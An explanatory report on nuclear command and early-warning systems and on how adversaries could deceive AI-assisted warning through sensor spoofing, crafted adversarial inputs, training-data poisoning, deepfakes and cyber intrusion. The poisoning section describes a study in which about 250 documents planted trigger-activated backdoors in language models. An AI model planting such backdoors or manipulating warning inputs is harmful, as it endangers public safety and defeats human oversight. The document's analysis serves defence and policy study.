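# Spoofing, cyber attack and the case for human control of nuclear weapons

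## How does a warning of nuclear attack reach a leader, and where does AI come in?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn a state of nuclear attack, inform its leader's decision and carry orders to its nuclear forces. Nuclear-armed states are modernising these systems, partly by adding artificial intelligence. The most relevant part here is early warning, which uses satellites, radars and analysts to detect missile launches and judge whether they are an attack. An adversary who fed an early-warning system false signals (spoofing) or broke into its computers might convince a leader that a non-existent attack was under way. That possibility is one argument for keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The United States, Britain and France promised to do so in 2022, and the American and Chinese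 presidents affirmed the same principle in 2024.

The value of such a promise depends on what information reaches the leader and how long he or she has to weigh it. Most of what follows is about the American system because it is the best documented. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that it comprises more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems, most of which serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones.

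### From launch to order

A warning begins with the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a constellation of US Space Force satellites that detect the heat of a large rocket engine while it is still burning. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what happens next. Ground stations process the signal and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Duty teams at NORAD and STRATCOM assign a confidence level to the warning and brief their commanders. They also consider other intelligence and the state of the world, so a signal is more likely to reach the president if the country is already in a crisis with an adversary. This is sensible because a real attack is more likely then, but it also means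 that a false signal is more likely to reach the president when it is most dangerous.

If confidence is high enough, a conference call begins. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, says increasingly senior people join the call until, if necessary, someone brings in the president. In a sudden mass attack, the officers would skip the intermediate levels. Some advisers may not join in time, and the president is free to ignore those who do.

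Meanwhile, radars at five ground stations, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can pick up intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes after launch. Officers then compare the radar tracks with the infrared data. Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight glinting off high cloud, for example, may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a given hour. If the errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm in the same hour is 1 in 1,000,000. That calculation no longer holds if a fault in a component shared by both data streams can cause errors in both.

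The president alone decides whether to launch, under a rule called sole authority that the National Security Council wrote into policy in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024. The president need not consult anyone, and no adviser has a veto, though officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with prepared strike options and secure communications. The president picks an option and proves his identity with a code from a card, but that code does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon centre turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and launch crews check it against codes in their own safes. A squadron of fifty silo missiles has five two-person crews. Two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, and nobody can recall a missile after that.

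The most detailed public timetable comes from Blair, a former missile launch officer. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) follows a Russian intercontinental missile from launch to impact. The reconstruction is unofficial, but other writers on the subject, including Knight-Boyle, rely on it.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile and send the data to the warning teams |
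| 4 | NORAD and STRATCOM teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If it is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
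| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and authenticates it |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon centre formats and transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | The silo missiles fire |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

### How long the president has

The timings in the table imply that the president must decide by about minute 17 if the silo missiles are to leave before warheads start landing at about minute 27. After the decision, an exchange of codes comes first, then the command centre needs about two minutes to send the order, the crews need two to prepare the missiles, and the missiles take five to leave. The briefing ends at minute 10, which leaves seven minutes to decide. Radar confirmation comes between minute 10 and minute 15, so a president who waits for it has between two and seven minutes left.

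Published estimates cover much the same range. *Defense Primer*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, puts the time to decide at less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time officers spend confirming that an attack is under way and is not a false alarm. The figures probably differ more because the analysts count different things as deciding than because they disagree about missiles.

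The hurry comes from one option, launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike and before it has destroyed them. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that this option entered American war plans in the Carter and Reagan years. It is meant to keep silo missiles, which sit in fixed places, from being destroyed before they can be fired. Submarines at sea can fire later. In Blair's timetable they begin at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president can therefore always wait and retaliate with the weapons that survive. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina argue, in a passage that Knight-Boyle quotes, that American policy pushes the president towards launching anyway. Congress was worried enough to order a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. The resulting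 report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, opens with the concern that the United States might launch on a false warning.

Blair's timetable does not cover missiles fired from submarines, and fewer public figures exist for them. Unofficial estimates commonly give a missile fired from near the American coast a flight of around 10 to 15 minutes. If detection and the first assessment still took four minutes and notification another five, warheads could be landing on Washington as the president's briefing ended, so some steps would have to be shortened or skipped. A 1975 RAND report, among the National Security Archive's documents, put the time from a president's launch decision to American Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. That would leave eight minutes of a 15-minute flight, or three minutes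 of a 10-minute one, for everything from detection to decision. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

### Two kinds of error, and three kinds of human role

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or fail to report one that is (a false negative). With a given set of sensors, the designer must trade one error against the other, because a system that flags fainter signals will miss fewer missiles but raise more false alarms. After a false negative, a country may lose its silo missiles and its leader may lose the chance to respond at all, while a false positive could start a nuclear war under a launch-under-attack policy. American warning centres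 have produced false positives more than once. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, says of such warnings that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

Deciding, approving and interrupting are different human roles. A person decides when he or she can examine the evidence, consider alternatives (including doing nothing) and choose among them. Someone who only approves accepts an answer that a machine or staff has already framed. Someone who can only interrupt watches a process that will finish unless he or she stops it in time. Military writers tend to call the first two "in the loop" and the last "on the loop", which obscures the difference between deciding and approving, the distinction most at risk in a seven-minute conference. The president formally decides, but in practice he would be choosing from a list that a former military aide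 to Bill Clinton likened to a Denny's breakfast menu, based on a summary prepared by others.

### Where AI comes in

In this chain, AI could process raw sensor signals, combine several sources into one picture, advise on options, or decide whether to launch. AI-assisted early warning covers the first two uses, in which machine-learning software sorts, combines or interprets sensor data before a human judges it.

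The need is clearest in sensor processing, because infrared satellites detect many things besides missiles. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports about 1,200 false alarms for every real launch. These are stray tracks on an analyst's screen, far short of a call to the president, but someone has to sort them. In January 2024 C4ISRNET, a defence trade outlet, described software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing to help, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The software, which is trained on real-world data, compares an object's speed, shape and altitude with profiles of known missiles and marks the tracks that do not fit. A human operator still sees each marked track and decides. John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge, said, "I've never heard of replacing the human in these scenarios."

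The headline claim is that the software cuts false tracks by 80%. Even if that is accurate, the analyst would still see about 240 false alarms for each real launch. The claim also leaves out how often the software marks a real missile as a false track, which matters because a system can always reduce false alarms by missing more real missiles. Stengel said that the design must not let a real missile be classified as false, but that is an aim rather than a measured result. And when a foreign military fields a new weapon, someone has to add it to the training scenarios before the software can take it into account.

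Northrop planned to deliver the machine-learning software in early 2025, with operational use to follow that year, but there is no public confirmation that this happened. As late as November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) described the software only as something Northrop was developing in 2024, and qualified its benefits with "if successful". It describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. The Space Force's Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted new processing software for its missile-warning satellites on 23 September 2025. The command called this software faster, more accurate and "more automated", but did not mention AI.

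Whether AI already helps fuse nuclear warning data depends on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop of thirty specialists in Washington, reports that the United States already uses "classic" AI to fuse data from several command centres for early warning. Classic AI here means programs that follow rules people wrote, rather than models that learn patterns from data. That definition covers a good deal of ordinary software. The government was "likely exploring" machine learning too, but it was unclear whether officials were considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

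The Pentagon is now seeking a more ambitious system, as Peck (2026) reported for Defense News on 11 September in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. The buyer is the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces and has published its terms in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The unit wants software that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture, and displays new data within five seconds of receiving it, ideally within two. The outputs must come with confidence scores, visible reasoning and a record of where the data came from. They should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", which range from a person judging each alert to no human involvement.

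The document is a call for proposals with a deadline of 24 September 2026. It does not describe a working system or mention nuclear command, and Peck presents the project as an aid to missile defence, where an automatic reaction means firing an interceptor, not a warhead. Agahi nonetheless treats it as a sign of where nuclear warning is going. There is some reason to, since the Space Force unit that operates the warning satellites and radars also cues missile defences. If such software were used for nuclear warning, it would matter a great deal whether the duty officers still received the infrared and radar data separately, because a program that merges the two before anyone looks is a shared component that can undo dual phenomenology.

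Commanders have spoken enthusiastically in public about AI that advises on options, but there is no public record of the systems themselves. Such software might compare courses of action, predict an adversary's response or update lists of targets. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in March 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising NC3, and Saltini and colleagues note that he included decision support. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has spoken of using "data advantage, for decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. In STRATCOM's annual posture statement to Congress in March 2026, Correll described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission and pledged to keep nuclear decisions with humans.

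Calling AI "now integral" to the mission goes further than calling it "central" to a modernisation programme, because it describes present use rather than plans. That is a strong claim for a serving commander to put in writing, but it is also vague. STRATCOM's mission includes deterrence, strike operations and the whole of NC3, and the phrase does not specify where in that mission AI is used. It could describe a planning office that uses AI to search documents or a warning centre that uses it to grade an attack.

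Outside analysts disagree about whether AI is already being added to the system. Saltini and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is under way, partly because the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence of integration, because the companies describe the work as research and risk evaluation, and the laboratories do not run missile warning. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, held five months earlier, thought that much of the American system was too old to support AI in operations. They knew of no government guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add it, and they ranked planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. The workshop seems the better guide to the situation in early 2025. Correll's wording suggests that integration has progressed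 since then but doesn't indicate where.

There is no public sign that the United States has given AI any part of the launch decision or plans to. Both Cotton and Correll have ruled it out, and the president's sole authority to order a launch leaves no formal room for it. But software can influence the decision without making it. In Blair's timetable, the president is called only if the duty teams report medium or high confidence. If they came to rely on a machine's score when choosing between "none" and "medium", that score would strongly affect whether the president was called to make a decision at all.

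### Russia and China

Much less is public about the Russian and Chinese warning systems. Like the American system, Russia's pairs satellites with ground radars, and Saltini and colleagues describe both networks as vast, decades old and under a single decision-maker. China's is simpler and newer, and they argue that China can bring in current technology quickly because it has no Cold War hardware to retrofit. Their argument is not evidence that China has done so. No timetable as detailed as Blair's is readily available for Russia or China, but a missile takes about as long to fly from North Dakota to Russia as the other way, so a Russian leader who wanted to launch his silo missiles before they were hit would have about the same half hour. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that governments may respond to such gaps in their knowledge by assuming the worst,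 and come to believe that a rival has already connected automatic launch to its warning sensors.

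## How could an adversary deceive an AI-assisted warning system?

An adversary could put something false in front of the sensors, craft data that the model misreads, corrupt the model's training data, or plant false reports with the people who interpret the results. Some of these methods start with a break-in to a computer network, while others need no access to the computers. A state planning a surprise attack would want to hide it, while a state hoping to set two rivals against each other would want to fake one. Nobody has published a test of either deception on a real missile-warning system. The experimental evidence comes from civilian image detectors and language models, so its relevance to nuclear warning has to be argued for.

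### False signals in front of the sensors

To deceive the sensors, an attacker needs only to put something where they can detect it, but making it look like a launch is hard. The source of the false signal would have to be about as hot as a large rocket engine, start in a plausible place, and climb and accelerate like a missile for several minutes. The obvious choice is a rocket, but rockets are expensive and reveal where they came from, and faking a mass attack would take a great many of them. An adversary could also target radar, which locates objects by the radio waves they reflect, by transmitting false echoes. Those echoes would have to match a launch that satellites had detected in infrared minutes earlier.

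Decoys are better known from missile defence, where a missile can release light objects alongside its warheads so that an interceptor cannot distinguish them. Decoys do little to hide an attack from the warning system, because satellites detect the engine before the missile releases them. They may also make the attack look larger than it is. A state that wanted to hide an attack would do better with weapons that the sensors detect poorly, such as the stealthy cruise missiles that worried Blair.

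The main defence is dual phenomenology, which forces an attacker to deceive two kinds of sensor in consistent ways. Software such as Northrop's false-track filter should also help, because a crude fake is unlikely to match the profile of a known missile. But the same filter might hide a real missile that did not fit the stored profiles. The operator still decides, but because false alarms far outnumber launches, an operator who accepts the software's marking will usually be right, and may stop looking closely at the tracks it marks as false.

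### Inputs crafted to fool the model

An adversarial input is one crafted to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Learned models are prone to this because they don't work from a fixed rule that people chose and can check, such as "report a possible missile if the heat source stays above a set brightness for a minute". Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that one can in principle trace a conventional program from input to output, whereas a learned model's knowledge sits in a vast set of numbers that nobody can translate back into rules. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that neural networks, the usual kind of learned model, do not recognise patterns in the way people do. An input can therefore look harmless to an officer and still make the model report a possible missile.

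A simple warning model might classify detections by brightness and speed. On a chart of past detections, with brightness on one axis and speed on the other, missiles cluster in the top right corner and sunlit clouds in the bottom left. Training draws a line between the clusters, called a decision boundary, and the model labels each new detection by which side it falls on. With two measurements this is fairly safe, because a cloud would have to become much brighter or much faster to cross the line, and anyone could see the change.

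Real models use thousands of measurements, and small changes to all of them can add up. Suppose a model takes 1,000 readings, adds half of them, subtracts the other half, and reports a missile if the total exceeds 50. A glint of sunlight on cloud scores 20. Random noise that shifts each reading up or down by 0.05 mostly cancels out, and typically moves the total by about 1.6 (0.05 multiplied by the square root of 1,000). An attacker who knows which readings the model adds and which it subtracts can shift each one by 0.05 in the direction that raises the total. The total then rises by 50 (1,000 × 0.05), so the glint scores 70 and the model reports a missile, although no reading has changed by more than it would from noise. A fixed rule based on one brightness reading would have given the same answer as before, because that reading would have changed by only 0.05.

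Modern networks have curved boundaries, but small changes accumulate in them in much the same way. Fixed rules can be fooled too, since anyone who knows the threshold can try to reach it. But designers can anticipate how a rule based on a few physical quantities will fail, and fooling it usually requires producing real heat or motion.

Such attacks can work in the physical world. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) made patterned patches and placed them on or near cars. The patches "significantly" reduced a neural-network detector's ability to find the cars in images taken from above. The group also devised tests for conditions that make overhead attacks difficult, such as lighting, weather, season and the distance between camera and target. They concluded that models processing satellite imagery face a "palpable threat".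 *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) proposed a patch method for concealing aircraft, which are of more military interest than cars.

Both projects tried to hide real objects, and neither tried to make a detector report an object on empty ground. A pattern that works on a screen also may not work outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examined this problem with a detector trained on two public collections of images, one of everyday objects and one of cars seen from overhead. Five years after Du's experiment, the paper still described the effectiveness of physical attacks on aerial and satellite imagery as "relatively underexplored".

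None of this shows how a classified warning system would perform. The experiments used detectors that identify vehicles by their shape in ordinary pictures. An infrared satellite tens of thousands of kilometres away detects a missile as a moving point of heat and could not see a pattern painted on its side. An attacker would have to change the missile's heat or motion, which is much harder than changing its paint, or alter the data after the sensor had recorded it, which requires access to the network. The attacker would also need to know the model, or have a substitute similar enough that what fools one will fool the other. The system's owners can withhold the model and the data needed to build a good substitute.

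Developers can defend a model by training it on deliberately altered examples and checking its answers against physical limits, such as how fast a rocket can accelerate, but no general cure exists. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary sceptical of many fears about AI and nuclear weapons, describes this kind of robustness as historically "very challenging". It gives the difficulty as a reason why no government would trust AI with a launch decision. That is reasonable, but a government could keep AI out of the launch decision and still use a vulnerable model to sort the warnings that lead up to it.

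### No real attack to learn from

A warning centre has no examples of a nuclear missile attack on which to train an AI model, whereas a bank can train a fraud-detection model on millions of real frauds. In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) points out that the only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, came by aircraft. She expects that any AI for detecting nuclear attack would have to learn from missile tests, space-tracking data and computer-generated synthetic data.

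An AI model can learn to recognise a rocket launch from real data, because countries launch rockets often and satellites record them. But the only examples of a nuclear attack with several hundred rockets are simulations, which reflect what engineers expect an enemy to do. If the enemy does something else, the model has to classify a pattern unlike any in its training data, and the result will be largely an accident of how it was trained. Testing on simulated attacks doesn't solve this, because even 99.9% accuracy shows only that the model agrees with the simulator. Lin says that people can recognise a model's bad outputs only if they can check them against some known truth. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop reached a similar view and judged AI riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult.

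Realistic simulations can also cause false alarms. In November 1979, someone accidentally loaded a training tape into an operational computer in the American warning system, causing a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have judged the simulated attack to be real. A realistic training tape is designed to contain the data a real attack would produce, so only someone able to look beyond the data could discover the mistake. His conclusion assumes that the AI would have received its data through the affected computer, or that the tape would have imitated every feed. An AI with a separate connection to the radars might have noticed that they showed nothing. If either assumption holds, the argument is strong, and it applies to deliberate deception as well as to accidents. The more realistic the simulations used in training, the more firmly the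 model learns to classify that pattern as an attack, and the more damage an adversary could do by replaying one.

### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns so that it later errs in a way the attacker wants. The attacker needs access to the training data or to someone who handles it, such as an insider, a contractor or an outside supplier, but does not need access to the warning system while it is running. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by an American army lawyer who wants the United States to poison its rivals' military AI, describes a compromised engineer as the most effective and riskiest route. He thinks the United States is itself particularly exposed because its armed forces and their suppliers use open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data.

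The most useful poisoning for an attacker is often a backdoor, which leaves a model behaving normally until it meets a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are therefore likely to miss it. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest public experiment on backdoors planted in the first stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a language model's training data or only a fixed number of documents. If the attacker needs a fixed share, bigger models are safer, because they train on more text and the attacker has to supply more poisoned documents.

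The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary training text, each designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the output is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion word fragments in the largest model's training data, or 0.00016%.

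The team tested no number of poisoned examples between 100 and 250 in these runs, so the true minimum for this backdoor could lie anywhere in that range, although 250 is often repeated as a threshold. A subtler backdoor might need more. Souly and colleagues got similar results with two other backdoors, one that made a model switch from English to German and one that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the training data. Further training on clean text alone weakened the German-switching backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

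This experiment used language models, which learn from text that anyone can post on the web. A missile-warning model learns from sensor recordings and simulations that outsiders can't normally edit, and it isn't publicly known how many bad examples it would take to corrupt one. Its training set is also likely to be far smaller, so 250 bad examples would be a larger share of it and easier to find. But if the number of bad examples is what counts, even a huge archive of good data would not protect a warning model from a small number of bad ones.

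In missile warning, a backdoor seems better suited to hiding an attack than to faking one. An attacker hiding its own missiles controls how they look to sensors, so it could in principle supply the trigger that activates the backdoor. But it would have to do this without impairing the weapon, and a second, separate sensor might still detect the missile. An attacker faking an attack would have to produce the trigger somewhere else and account for the lack of radar detections.

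The defences against data poisoning are mostly routine. The system's owners can control who supplies the training data, check it before use, keep a trusted set aside for comparison and monitor the running model for odd behaviour. They have to keep doing this because warning software needs new training examples whenever a foreign military fields a new missile, and each update gives an adversary another chance to poison the data. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought the risk of poisoning by an adversary was "still high", partly because nobody yet understands well how these models fail.

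### Fake reports and deepfakes

The last kind of deception requires the least access, because an adversary may need only a social media account or a telephone number to reach an analyst or a leader with a false report. In the summer of 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. According to The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust*, a few recipients replied before security staff established that Rubio had not sent the messages.

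Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that deepfakes, which are convincingly altered or invented video, images or audio, belong among the risks of nuclear war. Her examples from the war in Ukraine include one of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. When American officials receive a missile warning, she writes, they try to verify it with both classified and unclassified sources, and may look at social media, foreign news and recent statements by foreign leaders. A fake in any of these could lead them to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on an ally. The president and many of his close advisers have reposted deepfakes on social media, and she thinks that misleading the president, who has sole authority over a launch, for even a few minutes could be disastrous.

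Dumbacher also worries that AI used to interpret warning data might "hallucinate" an attack. A hallucination is the machine's own error and requires no adversary, so better checking of video would not prevent it. She would instead keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command altogether and confine it to tasks such as cyber security and switching on backup power. Taken literally, this would exclude even the rule-based fusion of warning data already in use, which participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop considered low-stakes. Yet Dumbacher allows that the confirmation of a launch could be "partially automated". Her argument is much stronger against using learned models to interpret warning data than against using any software that might be called AI.

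A deepfake alone seems unlikely to trigger a launch decision. A video produces no infrared plume or radar track, so warning systems would not show a missile due in half an hour, and nobody would have to decide in seven minutes. A president shown an alarming video would normally have time to telephone someone. A leader could still act rashly, or frighten the other side by putting forces on alert, but the greater danger is probably a fake that coincides with an ordinary technical false alarm.

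Warning teams are supposed to take world events into account when they judge an alarm, so an adversary could make alarms far more believable by faking those events, without touching the warning system. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in a quiet week officers put the chance of a real attack in a given hour at one in a million. A sensor that never misses an attack, but gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, then reports missiles. The report should raise their estimate about 1,000 times, but that is still only about one chance in 1,000, and they would be right to suspect a fault. If a week of forged speeches and forged footage of troop movements had already persuaded them that the chance was one in 1,000, the same report would raise it to about one in two.

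*AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) describes a fictional scenario in which hackers working for one state forge a video of a second state's commanders plotting a strike and leak it into a third state's AI-assisted intelligence system. The third state then escalates. The paper called AI's effect on nuclear security "largely theoretical" at the time, and there is no public record since then of a deepfake entering a nuclear warning conference. But AI Frontiers reports that, in other settings, fakes have misled heads of state, including some who command nuclear weapons, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online.

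An adversary can overwhelm analysts with fakes even if nobody believes any particular one. In a 2026 essay quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Lin argued that AI raises the risk of escalation partly by "overloading analysts, compressing decision timelines". An analyst who has to check forty plausible reports has less time for the one that matters. A flood of fakes could also hide a real attack, or at least delay its recognition, because people who have seen many fakes may dismiss a true report as another. On the whole, however, false media are better suited to inventing threats than to concealing them.

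Software that detects deepfakes is one defence, but Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, emphasises institutions more than digital tools. In nuclear warning, the equivalent is to know where information came from and to act on it only after someone has confirmed it through a separate channel. Dumbacher notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American government, already labels machine-generated reports. She wants participants in emergency conferences to consider only verified and unaltered data, and suggests that future presidents might have to give intelligence staff time to validate the information before a decision. She argues that the United States can accept the delay because enough of its forces would survive a first strike to retaliate, and the submarines in Blair's timetable support her argument.

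### Do closed networks and several sensors make deception too hard?

An outsider would probably struggle to create a false attack by technical means alone. Warning data travel over closed military networks, so an outsider can't put poisoned examples on them or practise on the model. The outsider would also have to deceive both satellites and radars, in the right order and with tracks that agree, while duty officers looked for mistakes.

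Dual phenomenology, which checks a warning against two different types of sensor, is best at catching accidents, because they rarely affect both sensors in the same way at the same moment. It is weaker against a deliberate attacker, who would try to make both sensors fail together. A program that fused the two data streams would give the attacker a single target.

Requiring sensors to agree also protects better against a false attack than against a hidden one. If officers believed a warning only when both sensors reported it, an attacker could hide missiles by defeating either one. With a one-in-ten chance of defeating each sensor, and independent attempts, the attacker would have a 19% chance of defeating at least one. American teams do not apply such a strict rule, since in Blair's timetable they can notify the president on infrared data before the radars detect anything. But the more confirmation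 a system requires to guard against false alarms, the easier it becomes to hide a real attack by suppressing that confirmation.

The networks are also not completely closed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a "staggering" number of networks and sensors outside NC3 feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it. People also have to bring in and handle the training data. Closing a network protects it much better against strangers than against trusted contractors, and it does not stop a forged video from reaching a president's phone.

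AI can also help defend warning systems. Johnson and Krabill describe software that learns the normal behaviour of a network and flags departures from it, which may reveal an intrusion that people would miss. The Federation of American Scientists workshop suggested that AI could verify the identity of senders and the authenticity of signals in nuclear communications. Similar software could check whether infrared and radar tracks agree in time and position, whether an object's motion is physically possible, or whether a sensor's readings have begun to differ from those of nearby sensors. A machine can make thousands of these comparisons in the time an officer has for a few. This may well be the best use of AI in a warning centre, because the software can look for tampering without judging whether a war has begun.

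Software that detects manipulated data is another piece of software to attack, as Johnson and Krabill point out. Like the warning system, it also has no examples of a real nuclear attack to learn from. It learns what is normal from ordinary days, so it might flag a genuine attack as manipulation for the same reasons it would flag a forged one. It can usefully alert officers when two sensors disagree or someone has altered a file. But if the data are merely unprecedented, officers will need a source of information that did not pass through the same software to find out why.

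## How exposed are nuclear command systems to cyber attack?

An intruder in the computers and links of nuclear command could alter a warning after the software had classified it correctly, keep it from arriving, or block an order on its way to the missiles, all without fooling a model. Outsiders can't estimate with much confidence how likely such an intrusion is, because the relevant tests are secret. The public evidence consists of a few official audits (most of them about weapons in general), one well-documented breakdown and some recent tests of AI models on simulated networks.

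*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that American nuclear command works under an "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever go off without one. Jamming or cutting the communications links could stop a real order from reaching the forces. A forged order could cause an unauthorized launch, but only if its codes matched those in the launch crews' safes. A false warning of attack needs no matching codes. If it convinces the duty teams and the president, the president may issue a genuine launch order.

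Blocked launch orders also matter, because the case for waiting out a doubtful warning depends on being able to retaliate later. A submarine that survives an attack is little use for retaliation if the president can't reach it. Much of the literature on nuclear strategy assumes that the ability to retaliate is easy to obtain, but Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that weaknesses in command systems undermine this assumption.

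### Old equipment and new networks

Cortino and Murphy describe American nuclear command as a patchwork last significantly upgraded in the 1980s. Some of its links are ordinary telephone lines. *Defense Primer* reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernising the roughly 250 systems involved will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

One advantage of the old equipment is that attackers often cannot reach it over the internet. Age also helps protect the warheads. Homeland Security Today's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, said today's weapons generally contain little information technology at risk because they are so old. Weapons that enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

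Equipment can be compromised without a network connection. In the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence began tampering with IBM typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. Sixteen of them transmitted every keystroke to the Soviets, and the Americans found out only because an allied intelligence service told them. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) describes this case and another in 2008, when an infected flash drive compromised classified Pentagon networks.

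Old equipment also wears out. The Minuteman III missile has been on alert for 55 years, Davis, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told the Senate in 2026. The replacements for the old communications will rely on what Cortino and Murphy call "internet-like networks" and digital services, which may not have been tested in all the conditions of a nuclear war. Such networks carry more data and can send a message round a broken link. They also bring more software, suppliers and connections to other systems. *Defense Primer* notes that officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems, and that the Pentagon wants to use commercial systems.

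To take invented numbers, suppose a skilled attacker has a 1% chance each year of getting into each of 250 systems, and that the chances are independent. The attacker then has a 92% chance each year of getting into at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). The damage mostly stops there if the systems are isolated, but if they rely on each other's data, the weakest one may give the attacker a way into the rest.

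The Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, later urged that new nuclear weapon systems not be "networked by default", Federal News Network reported. That seems right, and it doesn't require keeping failing circuit boards in service, because a new system can be built with few connections.

### What the auditors found

The board's 2013 report is still the most alarming official document on the subject. Its 24-member task force worked for 18 months and sorted attackers into six tiers. Attackers in the lowest two tiers exploit known flaws, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. Those in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in well-protected systems, for example by tampering with parts or recruiting insiders. The board put only a few states in that group, including the United States, China and Russia.

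In general military exercises, small Pentagon red teams, which play the attacker, used tools that anyone could download. They disrupted operations so badly that organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. For nuclear forces, the board identified a lack of testing rather than a known way in. It reported that nobody had assessed most of the systems from end to end against a top-tier attack. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the question, but only for land-based missiles.

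It still expected nuclear deterrence to remain viable, but for reasons unrelated to how secure the systems are. It expected this "only because" the most capable attackers were a few states with a great deal to lose, and because it trusted the United States to identify who was behind an attack on that scale.

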